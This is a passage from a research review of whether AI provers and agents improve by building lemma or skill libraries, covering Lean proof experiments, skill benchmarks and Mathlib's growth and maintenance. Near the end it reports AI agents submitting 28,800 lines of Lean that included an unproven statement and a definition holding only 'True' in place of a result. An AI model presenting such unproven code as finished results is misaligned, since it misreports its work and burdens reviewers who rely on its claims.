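Their second test used competition-style theorems that had not been arranged to reward reuse. A different base model, Qwen3.5-397B, attempted each of 9,968 source theorems once, and the 5,546 proofs that Lean accepted became the library. For each new theorem, the system picked the eight most similar entries and showed the model their statements and proofs as examples before its single attempt.

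A test like this is invalid if the library already contains the test theorems in slightly different words, so five language models compared each of 1,000 candidate theorems with its 64 closest matches in the library. The researchers removed every theorem that at least two of the models flagged as a near-duplicate, which left 744.

The model proved 49.5% of these theorems without examples, 53.4% with relevant examples from a library of its own earlier proofs, and 49.6% with eight examples picked at random from that library. The improvement therefore came from the relevance of the examples and not just from a longer prompt. This is good evidence that a model can benefit from its own earlier proofs on ordinary problems, though the benefit is small.

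It is less clear that the library justified the resources it used. Over three runs, the model proved a theorem with the library but not without it in 351 cases. The net gain of 3.9 points is only about 87 of 2,232 cases, so there must also have been about 264 in which the model succeeded only without the library. Many of the successes in both groups therefore depended on luck.

When luck matters this much, trying again is a strong alternative to using a library. If the examples never made a theorem harder to prove, these counts imply that a second attempt without the library would have solved another 12–16% of the theorems, at least three times the library's gain. Building the library took about 13 attempts for every theorem in the test, so it could only save more attempts than it used if it were applied to a much larger number of theorems. Even then, its advantage might shrink once the model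 had several attempts at each theorem.

The same test is also one of the few that varied the size of the library.

| Stored proofs | Theorems proved | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | – |
| 1,000 | 52.8% | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 52.2% | 2.6 |
| 4,000 | 53.7% | 4.2 |
| 5,546 | 53.4% | 3.9 |

Most of the gain came from the first 1,000 proofs. The next 4,546 added 0.6 points, which is about as much as the score varied from run to run. One can turn this into a rough value for k, the exponent from the previous section, by treating the share of theorems proved as the rate at which the system could add new proofs:

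k = log(53.4 / 52.8) / log(5,546 / 1,000) ≈ 0.007.

This k is practically zero, so the model produced new proofs barely faster with a larger library. But compounding was unlikely in this test because the model saw stored proofs only as examples and couldn't cite them as lemmas, and no stored proof built on another. The full ProofEvolve system allows both, so its k could be higher.

### Facts that keep coming back

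Reuse should be easiest in repetitive work, such as checking computer hardware. Yang and colleagues tested CircuitProver, the system that stored a theorem and a note from its proof about adders, on 63 tasks of this kind. They tested the theorems and the notes separately, with up to 40 rounds per task. In each round, Lean checks the proof once.

| What the system could use | Tasks solved within 10 rounds | Within 40 rounds |
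|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43 | 58 |
| Notes only | 50 | 60 |
| Stored theorems only | 53 | 63 |
| Both | 56 | 63 |

With the stored theorems, the system solved five more tasks when it had no notes and three more when it did. Yang and colleagues conclude that the theorems help with the difficult cases, while the notes shorten the search. Since the system solved every task once it had the theorems, the experiment could not have detected any further improvement. They also don't describe keeping the circuits that supplied the theorems separate from those in the test. If some were the same, the system may have had help from its own earlier solution to a task.

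Another experiment shows how much work a prover can repeat when it has no lasting library. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) had AI agents write kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips (unrelated to Lean's kernel), and then prove in Lean that each one computed what it should. Two models each worked on 30 problems. An agent could save lemmas while working on a problem, but the researchers emptied its library before the next one so that earlier problems would not make later ones easier.

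In more than fifty of the sixty runs, the agents again proved the same simple fact about programs that fill an array one cell at a time. If all the cells filled so far are correct and the next one is too, then all the cells filled after that step are correct. Only the formula for the correct value changed between problems.

Browne and colleagues argue for better automation rather than the obvious remedy of keeping the lemma. They want the automated solver, which runs before the agent starts on a proof, to have such facts available from the beginning, so that the agent never spends its limited time finding or proving them. This is a good argument for basic facts that nearly every proof needs. But somebody still has to identify those facts, and a record of what agents keep proving would be a natural place to look.

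Claude Opus 5, the stronger of the two models, completed the Lean proofs for all 30 problems despite the empty library, while GPT-5.6 Terra completed 18. Browne and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the more complex problems to the weaker model's failure to re-prove standard facts in the time allowed. A library might therefore help weaker models most, and matter less for problems of a given difficulty as models improve. The benefit of storing this one lemma would not compound, because it would save about the same amount of work on every problem, however many other lemmas the library held.

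### What would a convincing test of compounding look like?

Most of these experiments compare a system that has a library with one that doesn't. A difference between the two can show that stored lemmas help, but not that they make further lemmas easier to produce. An experiment could test this directly by running the same frozen model in three ways:

- **Full library.** The system uses its stored lemmas both to solve problems and to create new lemmas.
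- **Flat library.** The system uses its stored lemmas to solve problems, but it cannot see them when it creates and proves new ones. No lemma can then build on another.
- **No sharing.** Each problem starts with an empty library. The system gets extra attempts until its total cost, including everything the full library cost to build, is the same.

If the full library outperforms "no sharing", it is worth the resources it uses. If it also outperforms the flat library by a growing margin as both grow, lemmas are building on one another. If the full and flat libraries keep performing equally well, each lemma saves some work but doesn't help produce the next.

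The test problems have to be hard enough that the system doesn't run out of room to improve, as CircuitProver did, and researchers need to check them for near-duplicates of what the library already holds. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suggest building artificial problems whose ideal library is known in advance. If a system fails on these, its designers can tell that it missed useful lemmas, whereas on ordinary problems there may have been none to find.

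Success on an artificial set would not show that reusing lemmas helps as much in ordinary mathematics. The successive chapters of an advanced textbook would be a fairer test, because later theorems depend on earlier ones but the author did not choose them to suit an AI system's library.

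## Do agents that write their own skills get better over time?

Agents that write their own skills sometimes improve, but in tests from 2026 the results ranged from clear gains to clear losses. Unlike lemmas, skills come without a proof, so an agent's library can collect harmful advice as well as useless advice. In one direct comparison, agents that only kept a record of their earlier tasks did just as well as agents that wrote skills.

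### Voyager: a library in Minecraft

The best-known early success is Voyager, the Minecraft agent from 2023. GPT-4 chose the agent's tasks and wrote its programs. It chose each task based on what the agent was carrying, what was nearby and which tasks the agent had completed or failed. It then wrote a program, ran it in the game and revised it in response to errors and messages, for example that the agent was seven iron ingots short. If a second copy of GPT-4 hadn't approved the program after four rounds, the agent moved on to another task. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to write general functions and included five skills retrieved from the library, so that new programs could call old ones.

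Wang and colleagues reported that Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as other agents, and made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster. The table shows the average rounds of prompting over three runs for Voyager, a version of Voyager without a library, and AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent.

| First tool made of | AutoGPT | Voyager without library | Voyager |
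|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond | Never | Never | 102, in one run of three |

Most of the 15-fold speed-up did not come from the library, since Voyager was still 13 times faster than AutoGPT without the library. Task order had a large effect, as the agent found 93% fewer items when it attempted tasks in a random order. The library seems to matter more later. Without it, the agent tended to stop making progress and never made a diamond tool. This fits the idea that skills build on one another, but it is weak evidence because even the full system made a diamond tool only once.

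A second test gives better evidence of reuse. The agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and attempted four new tasks, such as crafting a compass. Depending on the task, it took an average of 18 to 21 rounds with its old library and 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT failed all 12 of its attempts at these tasks without Voyager's library and succeeded in 4 of 12 with it.

These figures leave out the work of building the library. If that took the 160 rounds of the main experiment, saving about 11 rounds per task would make up for it after 15 tasks.

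### Skills written before the agent has tried the task

Voyager stored only programs that had worked. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that an agent writes without having done the task. The benchmark has 87 professional tasks, such as detecting network intrusions or analyzing company filings, and scores the results with fixed tests. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

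For three of these combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills. The agent read the task and, without solving it, wrote instructions for tasks of that type. A fresh session then received those instructions and did the task.

| Model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
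| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. The researchers looked through some of the runs to find out why. In many of the GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs, the agent never opened the skills. In one Claude run, the agent spent the whole session writing the skill and never produced an answer.

Some skills also contained errors stated as fact. In one task, the agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan, and its self-written skill gave the unit of measurement as millimetres. The agent followed the skill without question and got a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against assuming millimetres.

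The size of the loss is less certain. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier SkillsBench result in which self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points. The benchmark has since changed. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), version 1.1 shares only 79 of its 87 tasks with one earlier snapshot, and some of those 79 have also changed.

This does not test learning from experience, because the agent had no experience to save and could only write down what the model already knew. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OPENSKILL*, tested whether outside information would help. On SkillsBench tasks, skills written from the model's own knowledge lowered the pass rate by 1.6 points with Opus 4.6 and raised it by 7.2 with GPT 5.2. Their system searched documentation, code and the web before writing each skill, then revised the skill using tests it wrote itself. Skills written this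 way raised the pass rate by 18.1 and 17.1 points, close to the 19.0 and 19.8 from human-written skills.

So models can write skills nearly as good as people's if they have new information to put in them. But because this system researched each task separately, its results don't show whether a library improves over time.

### Learning over a series of tasks

Several benchmarks, including SWE-Skills-Bench, only test skills that somebody else has supplied. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents can write useful skills themselves. It has 166 office tasks in 20 families, and the tasks in each family share a workflow but vary in content. One family involves reading several ledgers, removing duplicate entries, calculating balances and updating a workbook.

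An agent started each family of tasks with an empty library. After each task, it received a description of its mistakes and could add, rewrite or delete skills before the next one. The table shows six of the 11 models.

| Model | Success without skills | Success with its own skills | Change in points | Share of tasks in which it used a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.65% | 71.08% | +8.43 | 46% |
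| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.31% | 34.94% | +6.63 | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.42% | 56.02% | +0.60 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.63% | 56.63% | 0 | 53% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24.70% | 24.10% | −0.60 | 67% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 52.41% | 46.39% | −6.02 | 85% |

Six models improved, four got worse and one stayed the same, for an average gain of 1.8 points. Opus 4.6 completed 14 more tasks, while Kimi completed only one more. Chance can easily move a score on 166 tasks by a few points, so the smaller changes are weak evidence of a real effect. Using skills often didn't guarantee improvement, since GPT 5.3 Codex used them the most and completed ten fewer tasks.

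Zhao and colleagues conclude that models differ mainly in whether they can repair a bad skill. Most could write a skill, but once a wrong one was in the library, models often repeated its mistake on later tasks. Opus 4.6 revised its skills after failures, for example when a spreadsheet task required it to handle stored cell values correctly. It wrote about one skill per task family, compared with more than five for each of the two Qwen models. But a small library isn't enough by itself, because GPT 5.3 Codex also wrote about one per family.

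Training might help models that are bad at maintaining skills. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called SAGE. The model works through chains of similar tasks and can use the skills it wrote earlier in the chain. The reward depends on whether it completes the tasks and on how it creates and uses skills.

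On AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps, SAGE achieved an 8.9% higher completion rate with 26% fewer steps and 59% fewer output tokens. The researchers had first trained the model on expert examples, and SAGE then changed its weights further. The result suggests that a model can learn to write and use skills better, but because the weights changed, it doesn't show that a frozen model can improve through its library.

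### Is the library better than a record of past tasks?

In SkillFlow, the agents with skills also received feedback on earlier tasks, which the agents without skills did not. The gains could therefore have come from the feedback instead of from the library. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, separated the two. They arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields so that later tasks would draw on abilities from earlier ones. They then compared three setups, using GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare:

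- **Separate tasks.** The agent starts afresh each time. The average score was 0.469 out of 1.
- **Context and feedback only.** The agent keeps its earlier work and the feedback on it but cannot write skills. The average was 0.585.
- **Context, feedback and skills.** The agent can also maintain a library. The average was 0.582.

Almost all of the improvement therefore came from context and feedback. On healthcare questions with short, exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 0.321 to 0.857 both with and without a library. The feedback may have taught it what form of answer the graders expected, which it could learn without storing a procedure.

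The results differed by type of task, which the averages don't show. Agents with a library did better on exact-answer questions in five of the six comparisons and equally well in the sixth, but they did worse on open-ended questions in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help an agent follow a fixed procedure or format, but can make it stick too closely to earlier solutions on open-ended tasks.

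Zhao and colleagues got a different result when they gave Opus 4.6 the full history of its earlier tasks instead of skills. Its success rate was 51.04%, compared with 62.65% when it had neither history nor skills. This suggests that their skill library did more than supply extra context. The result may differ from ContinualSkillBench's because the histories were longer or less helpful, or because there was no separate feedback.

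Results may also depend on how an agent uses its history. In an online discussion of *ContinualSkillBench*, its developers said that searching for relevant past records had done worse in preliminary tests than keeping the whole history. But the whole history eventually becomes too long for a model to read at once, so a library could have a larger advantage after thousands of tasks than after 100.

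### What goes wrong as a library grows

According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), most evidence that skills help comes from tests in which somebody has already picked the right skill for the task. In practice, an agent has to choose from its own library. Li found in the survey of 124 papers that a simple search over the whole library can work less well as the library grows.

*More Skills, Worse Agents?* examines two possible reasons why an agent might perform worse as its skill library grows. The agent might choose the wrong skill more often, or the longer list of skills might distract it even when it chooses correctly. The effect of wrong choices grew with the library and accounted for much of the decline, while the effect of distraction was too small to distinguish from zero.

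A made-up example shows how much choosing the wrong skill could matter. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks with the right skill, 50% with no skill and 40% with the wrong one. If it picks the right skill nine times out of ten, it completes 76% of tasks. If it picks correctly half the time, it completes 60%. If it picks correctly only a quarter of the time, it completes 50%, the same as with no library, even though the library contains a good skill for every task. Better retrieval could recover the whole loss without deleting any skills, though deleting near-duplicates would also make the choice easier.

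Weaker models seem especially likely to fill a library with near-duplicates. In ContinualSkillBench, GPT-4o stored more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less. The Qwen models in SkillFlow added a new skill after almost every task, even when it overlapped with an old one.

Merging everything into a few skills brings problems of its own, because each edit can make a good skill worse. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes three ways in which this happened:

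- **Edits that fit only the latest case.** The system kept rewriting a general rule for reading numbers from documents to suit each new example.
- **Bloat.** A spreadsheet skill grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including fixes for particular cells such as P6 to Q6. Each fix was correct for the task that prompted it.
- **Lost knowledge.** One skill contained a working method for calculating bonuses across income bands. A later edit fixed a different failure but made the skill worse at that calculation.

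Long skills can help less than short ones even when people write them. In SkillsBench, compact skills raised the pass rate by 19.0 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 19.0 for those with two or three. These comparisons are between different tasks, so the tasks themselves may explain part of each gap.

*SkillOps* (2026) compares such problems to technical debt, software engineers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder. Its system checks the library as a whole for skills that are no longer useful, compatible or properly tested. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the system succeeded 79.5% of the time, 8.8 percentage points more than the best alternative. It maintains the library using fixed rules and almost no calls to a language model, so maintenance need not take much compute.

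### Library Drift: 100 rounds of writing and pruning

*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives that name to what happens when a library grows without anyone removing skills that don't work. Retrieval gets worse, the agent receives skills it doesn't need, and its performance stops improving. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy and test it over 100 rounds. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by the same group, describes the same experiment in more detail and reports the same main results, so it isn't independent confirmation.

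The researchers used 100 short Python exercises that Claude Opus 4.7 had failed at least once in five attempts. They set aside 40 for testing and used 60 for practice. The model was frozen, and each round went as follows:

1. **Test.** The model attempts the 40 test exercises once each, with at most one stored skill per exercise.
2. **Practice.** It attempts the other 60 in the same way.
3. **Diagnose.** The same model, with a different prompt, labels the cause of each practice failure.
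4. **Write.** If at least three recent failures have the same cause, the model writes a skill for avoiding it. It can add up to two skills per round.
5. **Prune.** The system scores the skills and retires those that do badly.

The system scores each skill's contribution as

(successes − failures) / uses.

The system retires a skill that has been used at least 100 times and scores −0.10 or lower. A skill with 45 successes and 55 failures would just qualify. The library can hold at most 50 active skills, and when it is full, a new skill replaces the lowest-scoring one. The system keeps retired skills on record so it can bring them back.

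As the third part of the remedy, the system starts with a guide on how to write skills. According to the guide, each skill should name the programming pattern it applies to, cite mistakes the model actually made, and end with a concrete check.

The average test score rose from 0.258 (about 10 of the 40 exercises) before the first skill to 0.584 (about 23) over the last ten rounds. The researchers also tested versions with one part changed, running each version three times. The table gives the average score in the last ten rounds minus that in the first ten.

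| Version | Gain |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.328 |
| Model never sees the skills | 0.002 |
| System always supplies the top search result | 0.077 |
| No writing guide | 0.187 |
| Retires skills after 20 uses if they score 0 or less | −0.019 |
| Limit of 100 active skills instead of 50 | 0.317 |
| No merging of similar failure labels | 0.374 |

This is good evidence that a frozen model can improve on new exercises by using skills it wrote itself. The third row also fits the finding that choosing the wrong skill causes much of the damage in a large library. The full system lets the model reject all the search results, and most of the gain disappeared without that option.

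The evidence that pruning was responsible is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues say the experiment isolates library drift, and they point to the two versions whose scores changed by 0.002 and −0.019. But the first never used its skills, and the second deleted them too readily. Testing the effect of pruning would require a version whose library grows with no limit and no retirement, and the experiment didn't include one.

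Doubling the limit to 100 made little difference to the average gain, although results varied more between runs. Even in the full system, the retirement rule can't have taken effect quickly. With 100 exercises per round and 50 active skills, the average skill is used at most twice per round, so reaching 100 uses takes at least 50 rounds. The system wrote about 152 skills and retired 89. It probably removed many of these to stay within the limit, before there was enough evidence to judge them.

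The gain doesn't seem to have compounded either. The model used at most one skill at a time, so skills couldn't build on one another. It also practised on the same 60 exercises throughout, and its score levelled off in the later rounds.

*Ratchet* adds a second test with Claude Code, a coding agent, on bugs from real software projects. The success rate rose from 0.65 to a peak of 0.87 within 20 rounds. This peak partly reflects luck, because it is the best of many rounds. On the Python exercises, for example, the version that never had access to its skills still rose from 0.283 to a peak of 0.375.

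### What Ratchet's guarantee assumes

*Ratchet* also contains a mathematical result that limits how much harm a library can do. It is called a non-divergence result, and it gives a lower bound on the average success rate:

success rate ≥ p₀ − (τ + ε) − C × δ.

Here p₀ is the model's success rate without skills, τ is the retirement threshold of 0.10, and C is the limit of 50 active skills. After 100 uses, a skill's score should be within ε of its true contribution, except with a small probability δ.

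Any skill that survives has a score above −τ, so if the score is accurate to within ε, the skill lowers the success rate by at most τ + ε. The chance that at least one of the C scores is off by more than ε is at most C × δ, and the bound assumes the largest possible drop in that case. With ε at about 0.20 and δ at 0.001, the success rate can't fall more than 0.35 below p₀.

On the Python exercises, p₀ was about 0.26, so the guarantee is a success rate of at least −0.09, which is true of any system. The guarantee is more informative when the model does well by itself. With a p₀ of 0.65, as in the software test, the success rate could not fall below 0.30. The result also doesn't predict any improvement.

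Even this depends on the tasks continuing to come from the same distribution, but an agent's tasks and tools often change. It also depends on every active skill having been used enough for an accurate score. A new skill hasn't been, and it could do a lot of damage in its first 100 uses.

The most serious problem is the assumption that the score measures a skill's contribution without bias. The proof defines the contribution as the success rate with the skill minus the success rate without it, but the system's score doesn't use the second rate. Suppose a skill lowers success on some easy tasks from 95% to 50%. It has as many successes as failures, so it scores 0 and stays in the library. Another skill might raise success on hard tasks from 20% to 40%, but it scores −0.20, so the system retires it.

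The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the scoring rule the researchers describe. They acknowledge that the system retires skills based on correlation, not causation. One remedy would be to withhold each skill at random on some of the tasks where the system would have chosen it, and compare the results with and without it. This would take more attempts, but it would measure the quantity the proof requires.

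### Which conditions separate gains from stagnation?

To improve by writing its own skills, an agent needs information beyond what its model would write anyway, such as a successful attempt, specific feedback or good documentation. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that self-written skills work well when the agent has a successful attempt to learn from, but that on many difficult tasks it never gets one. The agent then has no working procedure to save for the tasks where it most needs help.

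The tasks also have to share steps that can be written down as a procedure. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) compares several methods for generating skills, using tasks that agents can't reliably solve without skills. The best method closed about 45% of the performance gap between having no skills and having human-written ones. Skills helped most on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow and sometimes worsened results on open-ended tasks. Using a stronger model didn't always help.

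Skills also have to be reused to save computing. *MUSE-Autoskill* estimates that a self-written skill saves about 139,000 tokens per use compared with a human-written one, so it takes about three uses to recover the tokens spent writing it. A library of skills used only once each would therefore waste computing even if every skill were correct.

Finally, the agent has to detect when a skill is wrong and either fix it or stop using it. Opus 4.6 seems to have done this better than most of the other models in SkillFlow. Pruning and size limits are easy ways to help, but removing skills too soon can wipe out the gains, as happened in the version of Ratchet with the stricter removal rule.

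Meeting these conditions might still produce only a one-time gain. Zhang and colleagues expect their library to make the model more reliable at things it can already do, without teaching it anything new. If so, the model could solve the same exercises without the library, given enough attempts, although they haven't tested this.

More reliable steps could still let an agent complete longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task about 11% of the time, compared with about 60% if it gets each step right 95% of the time. Each newly completed task could then supply a procedure for an even longer one. Voyager may have progressed from wooden tools to diamond ones this way. The frozen-model experiment from the section on compounding would test this idea if the new tasks were longer than the old ones.

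## What does the growth of Mathlib show about accumulated results?

Mathlib has grown under human review since 2017, much longer than any library in the experiments so far. It shows how often later proofs use stored results and how much work it takes to keep those results usable. Because people wrote most of it, it can't show how fast an AI system would build a library by itself.

Mathlib grew from about 140,000 lines of code in 2020 to 1.9 million by August 2025. The first count comes from *Growing mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025), a talk by a mathematician who works on the library, and the second from *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), a paper about its upkeep. The table compares the counts in Rothgang's talk with those in Rothgang's later talk, *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026).

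| | October 2025 | August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 230,000 | 285,000 | +24% |
| Definitions | 116,000 | 135,000 | +16% |
| Contributors | 650 | 770 | +18% |
| Reviewers, including maintainers | 53 | 60 | +13% |
| Maintainers | 26 | 28 | +8% |

Software generated many of the theorems and definitions, so the totals are higher than the number people wrote. Even so, the number of theorems grew three times as fast as the number of maintainers, who make the final decision on every contribution.

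### What keeps the library usable

Rechecking all of Mathlib takes little time. In the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, which runs independent checkers on the complete library, the fastest checker finished in 63 seconds. It takes more work to make sure that new results fit with old ones and that people can find and use them.

Mathlib's contributors share one set of definitions. Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, for example, because a vector space is a special case of a more general structure called a module. Theorems about modules therefore apply directly to vector spaces. Contributors also try to assume as little as possible in each theorem, so that anyone who cites it has fewer conditions to check. One theorem about integrals doesn't require a function to be integrable, because Mathlib defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0.

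Programs called linters look for bad style and common mistakes. One warns about unused assumptions, because an unused assumption often means that a theorem is true more generally than its author realized. Another prevents a problem that the library's growth causes. The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal using any of about 40,000 tagged items in the library. When somebody adds another item, `simp` may simplify the goal in an old proof further, and the proof's next step may no longer fit the result. The linter warns against following `simp` with a step that depends on the exact form of the goal.

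A maintainer must approve every change to Mathlib. Lean has already checked the proofs, so reviewers mostly ask whether a result is general enough, has the right name and place, and is easy to use. Review also teaches newcomers how to write for the library. To save the maintainers time, a larger group of experienced reviewers can recommend changes for merging. About a third of accepted changes receive such a recommendation.

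The community also tracks technical debt. When it moved about a million lines of Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4 in ten months, it left more than 5,000 notes where the translation needed a workaround. About 1,500 remained in August 2025. A script counts these notes and similar problems every week. Baanen and colleagues warn that this encourages people to fix the debt the script counts and neglect the rest.

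### One breaking change from start to finish

A result can stop working in a library even though it is still true. Baanen and colleagues describe how this happened when Yuyang Zhao redesigned part of Mathlib's algebra.

The positive whole numbers form a commutative monoid under multiplication, because the order and grouping of the factors make no difference and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. They are also an ordered monoid, because if a ≤ b, then a × c ≤ b × c. Mathlib used to have a single definition, `OrderedCommMonoid`, that combined all these properties.

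1. **The problem.** Mathlib also had packages for groups, in which one can divide, and for linear orders, in which any two elements are comparable. Two kinds of algebra and two kinds of order made four packages, and ten of each would make a hundred. When Lean needed to find out whether something was a commutative monoid, it searched the ordered packages as well as the ordinary ones.
2. **The new definition.** `IsOrderedMonoid` states only that the operation respects the order. A theorem now asks separately for a commutative monoid, an order and this link between them. Ten kinds of algebra and ten kinds of order need only 20 definitions plus a few links.
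3. **The dependents.** Every theorem that assumed `OrderedCommMonoid` needed the three separate assumptions instead. Mathlib accepts a change only if the whole library still compiles, so somebody had to repair everything in Mathlib that the redesign broke.
4. **Outside projects.** Other projects build on Mathlib and have to repair their own code when they update. To make this easier, Mathlib normally keeps an outdated name for several months, with a warning that tells users what to write instead.
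5. **The retired name.** Once the grace period is over, the old name can go. `OrderedCommMonoid` is no longer part of Mathlib.

The redesign cut the time Lean spent on these searches by 20% and made the whole library compile 6% faster. A similar redesign by Baanen reduced the work of compiling the library by 19%. Neither redesign added new results. A library that never revised its old items would avoid such redesigns, but it would have to keep its early design decisions however slow they became.

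Upkeep can eventually stop a library from growing. In a made-up example, reviewers have 1,000 hours a month, each stored theorem needs an average of six seconds of upkeep a month, and each new theorem takes six minutes to review. With 285,000 theorems, upkeep takes 475 hours, and the remaining 525 hours are enough to add 5,250 theorems. With 600,000 theorems, upkeep takes all the available time. Linters and automatic repairs raise this limit, and halving the upkeep per theorem would double it.

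### How often do later proofs use a stored result?

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extracted every direct dependency from a February 2026 copy of the library. The table shows how many other items use an item of each kind.

| Kind of item | Number | Median uses | Average uses | Most uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 243,725 | 1 | 5.5 | 58,686 |
| Definitions | 48,664 | 4 | 58 | 62,942 |
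| New types, such as the real numbers | 3,813 | 31 | 273 | 44,487 |

In Mathlib, 44.8% of theorems have no uses elsewhere in the library. This is partly because when a contributor proves a theorem about multiplication, a tool can generate the matching theorem about addition whether or not anyone needs it. In some areas with many such copies, more than 80% of theorems have no uses, compared with less than 20% in parts of analysis. But even among the theorems that Li and colleagues could match to a statement in the source code, about 38% have no uses. Some of these may be useful to outside projects or be final results that nobody expected to build on.

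The median theorem in Mathlib has only one use, so it isn't necessarily a bad sign when most of an AI system's lemmas are useful only once. Unlike LEGO-Prover's library, Mathlib also contains theorems that are used by thousands of others. The most-used theorems are not deep. One, with 58,686 uses, states that if a = b and b = c, then a = c, and Lean's own machinery relies on it constantly. The Chinese remainder theorem, a famous result in number theory, isn't among the hundred most-used items.

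Definitions account for more of the reuse than theorems. The average theorem depends directly on 31 other items, of which only five or six are theorems and most of the rest are definitions and types. This is partly because Lean inserts 74% of all dependencies automatically, for example to interpret a plus sign. Still, a library that stored lemmas but no definitions would lack much of what Mathlib's proofs share. In Boolos's curious inference, an extreme case, one good definition made an otherwise infeasible proof easy.

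The dependency graph has 84 layers, so savings could compound across many layers. However, the number of layers doesn't show how much each one saves, and some exist only because of how Lean represents mathematics.

### A larger archive made of separate entries

The Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection for the proof assistant Isabelle, had 4.8 million lines in 2025, about two and a half times as many as Mathlib. It consists of separate entries, about half of which analyse or verify particular algorithms. Counting theorems would be a fairer comparison than counting lines, but it still requires deciding which ones to include. For example, Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, planned to leave out automatically generated theorems when comparing large libraries.

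Separate entries let people contribute without first agreeing on definitions, but this makes the entries harder to combine later. Suppose one entry defines a network as a set of pairs of points and another defines it as a table of zeros and ones. A theorem from the first can't be used in the second until somebody proves that the two definitions are equivalent. Connecting every pair of ten incompatible definitions directly could require up to 45 such proofs.

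This structure still needs upkeep, because a new version of Isabelle can break old entries too. Baanen and colleagues cite research on classifying these failures and repairing the proofs automatically. The archive requires only new entries to pass its linters. An AI system could probably fill such an archive faster than a library like Mathlib, but each entry would be less likely to help with the next.

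### Does a bigger library make new proofs easier?

Mathlib grew by roughly 50,000 lines a year up to 2020 and by about 320,000 a year from then until August 2025. Taking the midpoint of each period as the size of the library, the formula from the section on compounding gives

k ≈ log(320,000 / 50,000) / log(1,020,000 / 70,000) ≈ 0.7.

This would mean that growth sped up considerably as the library got larger. But the calculation leaves out changes in the number of contributors, the time they had, and Lean itself.

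Commelin (2021), in *mathlib growth*, found that the library grew steadily in its first few years, apart from one jump around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The total number of contributors kept rising while the number of lines added per month did not, possibly because as many people left as joined. If the number of active contributors was constant, k, measured in lines, was close to 0 over this period. The jump suggests that people's free time affected growth more than the size of the library did.

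Proving power could increase even if the number of lines added stays constant, because later lines may prove harder theorems. The speed at which people can formalize new research is better evidence. In 2023, the mathematician Terence Tao and others formalized their proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers, in three weeks, before they submitted the paper. They could hardly have done this if they had also had to formalize all the basic algebra and probability theory that the proof relies on.

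Formalization was slowest where the library had gaps. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) recount in *MathlibLemma* that Tao found the interesting parts of the argument comparatively easy to formalize, while the "technical obvious steps" took longest, especially facts about independent random variables. Formalizing Carleson's theorem about Fourier series, a separate project, took 28 contributors and at least 35,000 lines of new code, including many basic results suitable for Mathlib.

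These examples are good evidence that stored results help people prove things that would otherwise take too long, but weaker evidence that the benefit grows with the library, because the projects also differed in difficulty and in who worked on them. Researchers could test whether the benefit grows by running the frozen-model experiment from the section on compounding with copies of Mathlib from different years. They would need a model that hadn't seen the newer copies in training, since it might otherwise remember lemmas missing from the older copies and prove them again.

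### AI-written submissions and the review queue

Mathlib's backlog began before AI agents could write large amounts of Lean. In the online discussion *Number of open PRs*, Tan (2024) reported that Mathlib had about 1,000 open pull requests, or proposed changes, in August 2024, and others estimated that about 200 of them were ready for review. By September 2025, just under 2,000 were open. AI tools have added to the backlog since then, but it is hard to tell by how much. thequantummilkman could not find any statistics over time, but mentions in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* (2026) that maintainers report more spam.

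A case from February 2026 shows why such submissions can take so much work to review. Paris (2026), in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, told the community about 28,800 lines of Lean that a group of AI agents had written. The mathematician David Loeffler found that many of the results were already in Mathlib. Others were not theorems. The code defined `JacobiThetaTransformation` as a statement but never proved it, which Lean allows because defining a statement does not claim that it is true. Another definition was supposed to state an identity but contained only `True` in its place.

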